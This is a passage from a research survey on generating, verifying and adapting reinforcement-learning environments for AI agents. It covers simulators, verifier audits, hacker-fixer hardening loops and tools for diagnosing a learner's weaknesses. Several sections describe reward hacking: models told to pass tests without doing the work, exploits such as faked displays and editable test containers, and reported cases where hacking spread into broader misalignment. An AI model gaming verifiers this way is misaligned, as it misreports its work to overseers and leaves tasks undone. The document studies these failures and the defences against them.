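To keep the simulator consistent, Lyu and colleagues record the calls and responses for each task. They put this record in the simulator's prompt, and the simulator repeats the earlier response when an equivalent call comes up. By the end of training, the record held about 30 entries per task, few enough to fit in the prompt.

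This rule works for tools that only look things up but could cause errors when an action changes something. Suppose an agent lists the songs on "Driving Vibes", adds "Blinding Lights" and lists the songs again. If the simulator followed the rule strictly, it would return the old list, because the two listing calls are identical. A database gives the right answer both times because its response depends on the current state as well as the call.

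Training in the simulated environments still worked. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on τ²-bench. The middle row is for a model trained only on the mathematics and search problems that Lyu and colleagues also included in their full training.

| Training | Airline | Telecoms | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| With simulated tool-use tasks added | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

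The simulated tasks therefore added between 12 and 19 points. Nearly all of this benefit disappeared when the instructions contained every detail and the agent didn't need to ask the user anything. A simulator with 235 billion parameters did no better than the one with 30 billion.

### Are programs better than simulators?

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training models on the same tasks and tools with either real code or GPT-5 as the simulator. The models trained with real code scored higher on all three benchmarks and at all three model sizes. They attribute the advantage to the code's more consistent responses.

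Another of their experiments suggests that the main advantage of a program may instead be that it allows a more reliable reward, with the consistency of its responses mattering less. They trained models in the code environments with a reward based only on the transcript, without the database check. Rollouts in the GPT-5 simulator were probably judged from the transcript too, because a simulator has no database to inspect. Compared with the models from the simulator, the models trained with the transcript-only reward in the code environments scored higher in four of the nine cases, lower in four and the same in one.

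Simulators take less computation to create than code environments but more to run. Lyu and colleagues used about 25,000 tokens to produce each task along with its tools and scoring rules. EnvScaler used about 74,000 tokens to write the code for one environment, and more than 1.8 million including testing, although one environment supports dozens of scenarios. During training, a simulator may have to generate about 20,000 responses for a single update with 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns each. In AutoForge's training, by contrast, running the code environments took only about a seventh of the time, and the language models took the rest.

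Simulators can cover more kinds of environment. Agent World Model leaves out services whose value lies in their content, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler has little support for open-ended settings such as web search. A language model can at least attempt a plausible response for any tool someone can describe. Li and colleagues suggest combining the reliability of code with the range of neural networks as one direction for future work.

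Both approaches involve invented facts. In the Spotify environment, the model invents the play counts once, and every rollout starts with the same numbers. A simulator keeps inventing facts as new calls arrive, so it has many more chances to contradict itself. *AutoGym* reduces the number of invented facts by basing its records on documents from the field and on web searches.

### What leading developers report

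Developers of leading models publish much less about their pipelines. According to Lyu and colleagues, the technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a MiniMax model all indicate that reinforcement learning for agents relies mainly on synthetic data. But the developers haven't released this data or explained in detail how they made it. Wang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline as writing large numbers of executable environments for general-purpose agents, and note that neither the pipeline nor the environments are public.

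All five of these developers are Chinese. Researchers at some large companies have published their own pipelines, including AutoForge from Alibaba and AutoGym from Amazon, but they don't disclose in these papers which environments the companies used to train their products.

This secrecy also makes the published experiments harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues note that, according to Alibaba's report, Qwen3-32B had already been trained with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks. The experiments with Agent World Model, EnvScaler, AutoForge and simulated tools all started from Qwen3 models. If the smaller models had similar training, their scores "before training" already reflect some practice in generated environments.

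## How is a generated environment checked?

Code that runs without crashing can still pose an impossible task or reward a wrong answer, as the bugs in Agent World Model's environments showed. A generated environment can go wrong in six main ways, and each needs its own check:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| It crashes or doesn't build | Build it and run a reference solution |
| The task can't be solved | Confirm that the reference solution earns the full reward |
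| It leaves out information the learner needs | Have someone solve it without seeing the solution or the tests |
| It rejects correct work | Try correct solutions that differ from the reference |
| It accepts wrong work | Try an empty attempt and slightly wrong ones, audit the verifier's source, and attack the verifier |
| It resets differently each time | Replay the same actions from the same seed |

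All six concern correctness. Li and colleagues also list diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world as parts of an environment's quality, but they consider only the methods for checking correctness to be well established.

### One terminal task, check by check

In a terminal task, an agent must do something at a computer's command line. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a task as a bundle of five parts: an instruction, data files, tests, an isolated container to work in, and an oracle solution, a reference solution included to show that the task can be solved.

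One such task appears in an audit by Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A server has to take screenshots in a web browser at three resolutions. The agent must set up a virtual display so that a standard command lists all three. A careful designer could check the task like this:

1. Inspect the files without running them. Wu and colleagues reject bundles with missing files, unsafe file paths or overlap with their test benchmarks. The container also mustn't include the oracle solution or hidden tests, because the learner could read them.
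2. Build the container, run the oracle solution and confirm that the tests give a reward of 1.
3. Run the tests on an untouched container and confirm that they fail. They would pass if the designer had accidentally left a working display in it.
4. Give the instruction and the container to a solver that hasn't seen the rest. Suppose the tests look for display number 99 but the instruction doesn't mention the number. The oracle solution passes because its author knew the number, while a learner that sets up display 1 fails.
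5. Try near-misses and equivalents. A near-miss, such as a display with only two of the resolutions, must fail. An equivalent, such as a working display with its settings in a different file, must pass.
6. Start again from a fresh container several times and repeat the same commands. If the tests sometimes query the display before it has finished starting, identical work will pass on one run and fail on the next.
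7. Read the tests for gaps, then ask a model to pass them without doing the work.

The last check exposed faults in this task. Zhong and colleagues' models found three ways to pass it without a working display, each by faking something the tests checked. A test that took a screenshot at each resolution would be harder to cheat, because the server needs screenshots.

Replaying seeds matters most in environments with random starts. In the guessing game, the same seed should always produce the same secret word. Otherwise, the rollouts in a GRPO group could have different words, and training would reward some rollouts for having an easier word.

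### What an oracle solution leaves open

Wu and colleagues use an environment for training only if its oracle solution earns a reward of 1. They describe this as evidence that the task is internally consistent. The check is limited, because tests that gave every attempt a reward of 1 would also pass it, and a single solution can't show how the tests would score other correct solutions.

The checks can also miss a mistake that appears in both the solution and the tests, because one model writes both of them as well as the instruction. If the model put the wrong resolution in the solution and the tests, the oracle solution would pass and every learner that followed the instruction would fail.

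An oracle solution may also work on one computer and fail on another. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the supplied solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In their setup, 22 solutions failed their own tests, ten produced no verdict and one environment didn't build. They attribute these problems to their setup rather than the benchmark. But a learner training on that setup would have run into the same problems, so a developer needs to repeat the oracle check on the computers that will run the training.

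*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* adds two checks to the oracle. An empty attempt must fail, and a language model must approve the environment against a list of quality rules. When human reviewers find a problem that the rules don't cover, a new rule is added for it.

AutoGym deliberately leaves details out of its questions. Before it creates any records, it confirms that the agent's tools can recover each missing detail. Once the tables are finished, it checks that they don't support another answer equally well. Noronha and colleagues also had people inspect every task they kept in the office-work experiments.

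Some faults become visible only when an agent attempts the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a review of real rollouts as well as the tasks themselves. The review found that some synthetic tasks relied on programs whose workings the agent wasn't supposed to see but could freely reverse-engineer.

### How much fails

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* collected 47,678 public terminal environments and kept 127, or 0.27%. Each environment needed a working oracle solution and had to meet quality standards. It also had to be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 failed at least four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average. The rejected environments were not necessarily defective, because the filter would also have dropped a flawless task that the model solved five times out of eight.

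Other studies better show how often generated environments are faulty. After three rounds of repair, Noronha and colleagues kept 297 of 350 tasks made with AutoGym's lower difficulty settings and 280 of 350 made with the higher ones. They also made 300 tasks with Agent World Model, and 217 passed a manual review of the verifiers and environments. The pipelines that Wu and colleagues compared took 1.9 to 2.9 attempts per accepted environment.

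Faulty tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. At AutoGym's higher settings, 57% of tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 before repair, but only 39% of the retained tasks were. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 109.

Checks can also pass tasks that can't be solved. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measures this in synthetic websites. Without the paper's repair system, 12.4% of tasks passed the internal check but failed both an independent analysis and a review by the researchers. With it, 2.3% did. Simple rules rarely raised false alarms but missed many defects. A single review by a language model found more defects but also led to more unnecessary repairs.

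Human-written verifiers have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the official verifiers of six benchmarks with solutions whose quality they had established separately:

| Benchmark | Confirmed fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | The database check misses a near-miss or an empty attempt | 57 of 146 |
| DeepSWE | Accepts a solution with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 |
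| Agents' Last Exam | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work | 27 of 82 |
| MCP-Atlas | The model judge changes its verdict on identical input | 72 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Accepts a damaged result | 6 of 33 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Accepts a damaged result | 3 of 39 |

The last two rows include only tasks whose oracle solution worked in the researchers' setup. The rates aren't directly comparable because the τ²-bench near-misses were targeted much more precisely than the damage to the Terminal-Bench results.

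τ²-bench is one of the benchmarks on which generated environments raised scores in the previous section. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, and in 23 of those the verifier checks nothing else. An agent that does nothing therefore gets full marks. On another 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an empty attempt but caught only about half of the near-misses.

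To find faults in Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code. It flagged 723 suspected defects, and a second model, instructed to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The researchers then wrote and ran solutions to test 70 of the suspected defects. The tests confirmed 36 and refuted two, while nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. Reading the code is therefore a good way to find possible defects, but a defect is certain only when a wrong solution passes or a correct one fails.

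An audit's result also depends on how hard the auditor looks. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had tests that accepted wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a later audit in which 25–28.5% of the tasks examined in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments, accepted a wrong solution.

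Language-model judges don't reliably catch side effects such as the deleted playlist in the Spotify example. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports a test of judges on 232 recorded rollouts that contained harmful side effects. The best judge identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them.

### Why training makes verifier errors worse

A faulty verifier in a benchmark produces some wrong scores. In training, it also changes the learner's behavior, because the learner repeats whatever earned a reward.

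Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time and a shortcut that does none of the work always passes. At first, the learner takes the shortcut in 1% of its rollouts. In a simplified form of training, each round copies the successful rollouts in proportion to how often they occurred, and the learner's honest skill stays the same. The odds of taking the shortcut then grow fivefold each round:

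| Round | Rollouts using the shortcut | Measured pass rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The measured pass rate looks like steady progress. An audit of the original learner's rollouts would probably have missed the shortcut unless it covered hundreds of them.

Shortcuts are especially a problem on hard tasks, because a learner that can't yet solve a task as intended gets reward only by taking a shortcut. If seven of eight rollouts fail and one passes by a shortcut, GRPO reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it would a real solution. A designer that selects tasks by learnability could make this worse, because occasional use of a shortcut makes an impossible task look partly learned.

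Random verifier errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, regardless of what the mistakes are. Correct work still gets more reward on average, so training is slower but moves in the right direction. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a proof, for a simplified model, that an agent trained with a noisy verifier learns the right policy as long as the verifier accepts correct work more often than wrong work. It contrasts this with experiments in which consistent false acceptances caused training to stall or collapse. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because a rare error that the agent can reproduce at will matters more than a common one that it can't.

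The measured damage varies. In one experiment cited in the same paper, making half of the training verifiers too permissive reduced the learner's true capability by seven points. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on faulty and repaired tests for programming problems, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the effects in that comparison as bounded. A fault may do little harm if the learner never finds it or if doing the task properly is as easy as exploiting the fault.

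### Attacking the verifier before the learner does

Zhong and colleagues measured how many existing tasks have exploitable verifiers. They gave 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the tests, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A language model separated cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 tasks it had flagged.

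This shows which tasks a model can cheat on when asked, but it doesn't measure how often a learner would cheat unprompted. A learner may also find exploits the model missed, because training gives it many more attempts.

The researchers then used three language-model agents to repair verifiers in a loop:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to pass without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit.
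3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The loop stops when the hacker fails or after ten rounds of attack. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger model might find without seeing the code. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same testing code.

Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, and the researchers tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models. They used KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, and 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

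| Benchmark | Kind of attempt | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Honest work | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | Model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench | Honest work | 76% | 65% |

The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks on KernelBench also fell from 61% to 0%. KernelBench is a favourable case, because its tasks share one verifier and a repair made for one task helps the others. Terminal-Bench has many kinds of test, and its verifiers remained vulnerable to most of the known exploits that had worked before.

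The 98% figure for honest work on KernelBench depends on a repair made after the loop had finished. To save computation on KernelBench, the researchers had used the oracle solution in place of the solver. The oracle solution didn't use the standard method for loading custom code, so it still passed after a fixer blocked that method. The final verifier rejected every honest attempt by both test models until the researchers had a fixer relax it.

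Terminal-Bench used a real solver, but its hardened verifiers still rejected more honest work. In a task about repairing a statistical program, for example, a new test blocked a way of faking success but also rejected programs that used a slightly different, legitimate formula.

Some faults cannot be fixed by changing the tests. One task asks the agent to erase a file so that nobody can recover it, but a test inside the container cannot distinguish secure erasure from ordinary deletion, so the task needs different infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues describe a broader weakness of this kind. Three well-known benchmarks ran their tests in containers that the agent's work could modify, which let an exploit score 100% on all three without solving any tasks.

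### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Hardening leaves some exploits in place, and a model that finds one may learn other behaviour along with it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning runs in which misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend) increased clearly when the model began to hack its reward. There was no such increase in runs where the model never learned to hack.

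The researchers tested two ways of limiting the spread. The first, inoculation prompting, presents the hack as acceptable during training, which is meant to give the model less reason to associate hacking with misbehaving in general. Models trained this way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

The second approach was to train the model beforehand on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate and under adversarial questioning, but it still became misaligned. A model's statements about hacking may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from hacking. Even inoculation prompting doesn't solve the original problem, because the model still hasn't learned the task.

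### Inheriting a verifier or writing a new one

A designer that modifies an existing environment can write a new verifier or keep the human-written one, as a system called EnvHarness does. Keeping it takes little work and preserves the benefit of any earlier review and repair, but it limits what the designer can change. For example, if a new version of the display task required a fourth resolution, the old tests would pass work that left it out.

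Zhang and colleagues studied the alternative, in which a coding agent writes a verifier from the task and its starting environment without seeing a solution. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to an ordinary coding agent: a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine principles for writing fair tests. For example, the database takes precedence over the conversation, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so.

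They compared the verdicts with those of official verifiers, after excluding cases where they had found the official verdict to be wrong. Their measure, Cohen's κ, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the researchers counted a missing verdict as an error. Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. It did better than seven ordinary coding agents that used the same language model, but its verifiers were still far from interchangeable with the official ones.

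Generated verifiers mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers generated by Veritas rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the oracle solutions. Official verifiers erred mainly by being too lenient. Of the 158 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that remained after the second model's review, 91 made a verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

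Adding more checks can make a verifier too strict. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the other two additions, the agent wrote more checks, and they rejected more correct work. The score on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the unmodified coding agent's 0.56. Missing knowledge can also cause a verifier to reject correct work. In one airline task, an ordinary agent wrote a verifier that gave the customer no free baggage allowance, so it rejected a correct booking with one free bag.

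A good generated verifier can avoid guesswork by creating test cases with known answers. One scientific task is to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. An ordinary agent's verifier tested the program only on signals from an undamaged plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always gave the plate's centre. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three chosen points and checked whether the program found them.

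For training, a verifier that is too strict is usually less harmful than one that is too lenient. If a verifier rejects all correct work, it produces groups of failures that waste computation and from which the learner learns nothing. With a lenient verifier, the learner can learn to cheat. Strictness is also easier to detect when the designer has an oracle solution, because a verifier that rejects it is faulty. Pipelines such as AutoGym, which plan the solution first, can run this check on every task, although KernelBench shows that one accepted solution isn't enough to validate a verifier. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a model with their generated verifiers, so it is unknown how much a learner benefits when verifiers agree more closely with official verdicts.

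## How are a learner's weaknesses found and turned into tasks?

A solvable, correctly scored task can still be useless to a particular learner. To find out what a learner needs, a designer can run the learner first and build tasks from the results. The simplest approach uses the pass rate to decide whether to make a task harder or easier. A designer can also have a language model read the rollouts and work out what went wrong. The designer can then build new environments around that diagnosis or alter the environment in which the learner failed. In all the systems below, the designer stays fixed even when the learner trains.

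### Choosing a rewrite from the pass rate

Envs-FORGE starts from 100 existing terminal tasks, called seeds. Wu and colleagues run the learner on each seed, estimate its pass rate *p*, and choose one of six ways to rewrite the task. The rewrite can make the task harder, easier or merely different, and it can either keep the same chain of skills (depth) or move to a neighbouring skill or type of task (breadth).

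The system predicts the new pass rate with the formula

*p*′ = *p* + Δ × γ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Δ is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for one that is merely different. γ is 1 for a change in depth and 0.65 for a change in breadth. The score of a rewrite is

*F* = exp(−(*p*′ − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

which peaks at 1 when the predicted pass rate is 50%, where a group of rollouts carries the strongest signal. For a seed with a pass rate of 80%, the options look like this:

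| Rewrite | Predicted pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harder, in depth | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Harder, in breadth | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Different, in depth or breadth | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Easier, in breadth | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Easier, in depth | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues choose the rewrite with a mixed-integer program, a general method for optimising yes-or-no decisions, which can also require a batch of tasks to cover certain skills. Without such requirements, the program reduces to a simple rule based on each seed's pass rate. Seeds above about 71% become harder in depth, those between 58% and 71% become harder in breadth, and those between 42% and 58% change without becoming harder or easier. Below 42%, the rule is mirrored and seeds become easier.

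A language model then rewrites the whole task, from the instruction to the tests. One seed task required the learner to install a logging program as a system service, route and rotate its logs, and monitor them for trouble. The learner never succeeded, so the system chose an easier version. The new task has no live services and only requires the learner to analyze fixed log files, for example by detecting repeated restarts and ranking recent errors. Its predicted pass rate is 25%.

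Wu and colleagues make clear that these predictions are assumptions, and one of their examples suggests how inaccurate they can be. In a seed task with a pass rate of 53%, the learner must repair several corrupted chess games and solve chess puzzles. The formula selects a rewrite that should leave the difficulty unchanged. But the new task contains a single game with one illegal move, and the instruction gives both the move and its correction. The new task is probably much easier, yet its predicted pass rate is still 53%. A few rollouts by the learner would have exposed the error, but the acceptance test runs only the oracle solution.

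To test the whole system, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 100 verified environments from each of four methods. The other three methods use a fixed prompt recipe for every seed to request a close variant (few-shot prompting), a related task (Self-Instruct), or a deeper or broader task (Evol-Instruct). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two Terminal-Bench-style test sets and on SWE-bench Verified.

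| Training environments | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Few-shot | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

On tb-core, the best fixed recipe gained 6.8 points and Envs-FORGE gained 9.2, so most of the benefit came from practising on verified environments of any kind. The formula may not account for all of the remaining 2.4 points, because Envs-FORGE's prompts also specify which skills to preserve and which files to change, and the fixed recipes lack these instructions. A fairer test would keep the prompts and choose among the six rewrites at random. Wu and colleagues leave a comparison without the solver to future work.

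A pass rate also doesn't show why a learner fails. The learner that never completed the logging task may have been unable to install the service or to analyse the logs. The easier version removes the installation, so it teaches little to a learner that could already analyse logs well.

### Naming the missing capability

Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to find the reason by comparing successful rollouts with failed ones. They define a capability as one or more actions without which an agent can't solve some of the tasks in an environment. For a customer-service agent, one capability is finding the right customer's record. Their system looks for missing capabilities as follows:

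1. Run the learner in the target environment and separate the successes from the failures.
2. Have a language model read the rollouts and draw up a list of capabilities, each with a fixed name and description.
3. Have the model label every capability in every rollout as not needed, present or lacking.
4. Among the rollouts that needed a capability, compute how often it was lacking in failures and how often in successes.
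5. Keep the capability if the rate in failures is at least 20 percentage points higher, and if at least 10% of all failures lack it.

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 rollouts. It needed to check the refund policy in 40 of the failures and skipped the check in 24 of those (60%). It needed the same check in 25 of the successes and skipped it in 5 (20%). The gap is 40 points and 24 of the 60 failures lack the check, so the system keeps this capability. If the agent also doesn't confirm the customer's name in 90% of failures and 90% of successes, the system ignores that omission because the gap is zero, even though it is more common.

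Four capabilities passed this test on τ²-bench, and Kang and colleagues give an example of a failure in each:

- **Reading structured data.** The agent looked up flights and took the price of the wrong cabin class.
- **Calling tools precisely.** It sent a refund to the customer's gift card, although the customer had paid by credit card.
- **Finishing every part of a request.** Asked to cancel two reservations and change a third, it cancelled one and said goodbye.
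- **Checking preconditions.** It cancelled a flight that the airline's rules didn't allow it to cancel.

A second language model then writes a training environment for each capability. In an example from ToolSandBox, another benchmark of tool use, a user asks the agent to turn on wifi, but the call fails because the device is in low-battery mode. The agent reports the error and stops, when it should turn off low-battery mode and try again. The environment for this weakness uses random seeds to produce requests that run into such obstacles, as well as some ordinary requests. A rollout earns 0.6 for getting the service to work and up to 0.4 for telling the user the result.

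TRACE gives the model that writes the environments a description of the capability, examples of the failure and a long list of design rules. Under these rules, the environment should use the target's tools but invent new data. The learner should succeed about 30–60% of the time, and at least 60% of its GRPO groups should contain more than one reward value. At least 100 trial rollouts are required to check the rewards. Like Envs-FORGE, TRACE aims for moderate difficulty, but it measures difficulty on the finished environment.

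For each capability, GRPO trains a separate adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. A gate, another small set of trained weights, then selects one adapter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
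|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9 | 26.0 |
| GRPO in the target environment | 37.8 | – |
| Agent World Model's environments | 38.4 | – |
| Capabilities described in the prompt | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| One capability, one adapter | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| All capabilities, one shared adapter | 40.9 | – |
| All capabilities, separate adapters (TRACE) | 48.2 | 41.0 |

For the fourth row, Kang and colleagues gave the same list of capabilities to GEPA, a method that refines prompts by trial and error. On both benchmarks, the refined prompt helped less than training on just one of those capabilities.

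The evidence that the diagnosis itself helps is weaker. With one shared adapter, the model trained on the targeted environments solved 67 of the 164 τ²-bench tasks, only four more than the model trained on Agent World Model's general-purpose environments. With separate adapters, it solved another 12. In the first version of the paper, Kang and colleagues had the model pick a single adapter for each task and still reached 47.0%, so keeping the adapters separate seems to matter more than how the model chooses among them. They did not train separate adapters on Agent World Model's environments, so some of TRACE's advantage may come from its separate adapters and would appear with untargeted environments too.

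The τ²-bench result is also limited because the diagnosis drew on failures in that benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, Kang and colleagues did all the diagnosis and training on a separate set of problems, so the rise from 26% to 41% is better evidence that the method helps on new tasks. A learner trained for τ²-bench also improved slightly on ToolSandBox, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 after ordinary GRPO and 0.41 without training. But it completed only 20 of the 129 scenarios perfectly, one more than the untrained model.

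### Reshaping an environment that already works

A new environment needs a new verifier, which brings risks. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by wrapping an existing environment in a layer of code. The layer changes what the learner starts with, sees or can do, but leaves the original program and its verifier unchanged.

One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the learner explores through text. The task is to put a clean mug on the desk, and the mug is in plain view. Three kinds of wrapper can change it:

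- **A Stage** performs some ordinary actions before the learner starts. It might put the mug in a drawer and close the drawer.
- **A Contract** changes the interaction. It might block certain actions or cut the description of the room to two sentences.
- **A Chain** adds a second task, such as heating a potato, and counts the rollout as a success only if the learner completes both.

A designer called EnvRigger, which uses the same language model as the learner in the main experiments, writes Stages and Contracts automatically. Suppose the learner always finds the mug when it is in plain view. The process might go like this:

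1. **Observe.** EnvRigger runs the learner five times, and every rollout succeeds.
2. **Diagnose.** It reads the rollouts and notes that the learner has never had to search for anything.
3. **Write.** It writes a Stage that hides the mug in the drawer.
4. **Validate.** It runs the learner five more times. If the results are mixed, it can accept the change. If the learner always succeeds or always fails, it revises the wrapper or gives up.

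The write and validate steps can repeat up to five times. The verifier still checks only whether a clean mug is on the desk, so it doesn't matter that the mug started in a drawer.

Hiding the mug leaves the task solvable, because the learner can open the drawer. A Contract could instead make the task impossible, for example by blocking the command that opens drawers. Validation should catch this because every rollout would fail. But if a task has a true pass rate of 10%, five rollouts will all fail 59% of the time, so a designer that rejects every task with no successful rollouts will discard many hard but solvable tasks.

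Huang and colleagues also tested whether EnvRigger could reach a chosen difficulty. They set a target pass rate of 40–60% for 100 ALFWorld tasks and measured each task with ten rollouts. The share of tasks in that range rose from 6% to 80%. The true share is probably lower, because EnvRigger will have accepted some tasks whose measured pass rates fell in the range by chance. Even if every task had a true pass rate of exactly 50%, ten independent rollouts would give a result in the range only 66% of the time. Still, measuring the effect of each change gives a designer a clear advantage over assuming it.

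### Written skills and trained weights

In most of the EnvHarness experiments, the learner's weights stay frozen. A language model reads the learner's rollouts in the reshaped environments and writes short pieces of advice, which Huang and colleagues call skills. One skill is to run the relevant tests before and after changing any code. The learner receives the skills in its prompt when it attempts new tasks. The table compares these skills with ones written from rollouts in the original environments. Each figure is an average over three runs.

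| Benchmark | No skills | Skills from original environments | Skills from EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar arrangements | 62.6 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar arrangements | 60.7 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

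The largest improvement over skills from the original environments is 9.0 points, on unfamiliar arrangements in ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified and OfficeQA, the improvements are about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed one type of ALFWorld task while collecting skills and then tested the learner on that type. On average, the learner succeeded 63.7% of the time with skills from EnvHarness, compared with 60.6% with skills from the original environments. The effect ranged from a gain of 16.4 points on cleaning tasks to a loss of 8.7 points on heating tasks.

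In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train the weights of a different model, Qwen3-8B. They trained one copy in the original environments and another in the reshaped ones. WebShop, the second benchmark, is a simulated online shop.

| Measure | Original environments | EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar arrangements | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar arrangements | 89.6 | 88.8 |
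| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| WebShop, success rate | 66.0 | 67.4 |

Written skills helped most on unfamiliar arrangements, with a gain of 9 points. Performance on these arrangements was the only measure that fell after weight training, though the drop was a single task out of 134, so it isn't evidence of harm. Still, the gain from written skills doesn't show that weight training in the same environments would help a learner with unfamiliar arrangements.

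Some of the skills also solve problems that EnvRigger created. In one case, EnvRigger made the standard command for running software tests fail with a false "command not found" error. The learner started the tests from inside Python instead, and this workaround became a skill. It may be useful on a computer where the command really is broken, but the original task had no such fault, so the skill does not correct a mistake the learner used to make.

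EnvRigger can repeat the process as the learner collects skills. On SWE-bench Verified, the learner's success rate rose from 47.7% to 54.8% over 300 reshaped environments, compared with a rise to 52.1% over 300 original ones. But useful changes became harder to find. By the third round, the learner always succeeded on about a third of the training tasks, and EnvRigger couldn't produce an acceptable harder version of any of them.

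### Diagnosing whole environments and single turns

TRACE and EnvHarness diagnose particular mistakes, whereas *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the environments in which a learner is weak. It has 1,978 environments, with databases that a language-model agent built from material on the web. In each round of training, the system picks five environments from each of 20 categories and writes new test tasks for them, so that the learner can't score well by remembering old ones.

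A language model with a Python interpreter and search tools then examines the failed rollouts and the error rates in each category. It ranks the weakest environments and writes guidelines for new tasks, such as practice in updating records correctly. The task generator follows these guidelines, and training continues on the new tasks. A task is kept only if a solving agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. This filter shows the task is solvable, but not whether its difficulty suits the learner.

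The 8-billion-parameter Agent-World model scored 61.8% on τ²-bench. Its training also included imitation of 40,000 rollouts from another model and reinforcement learning in a broad range of environments, so this score alone can't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

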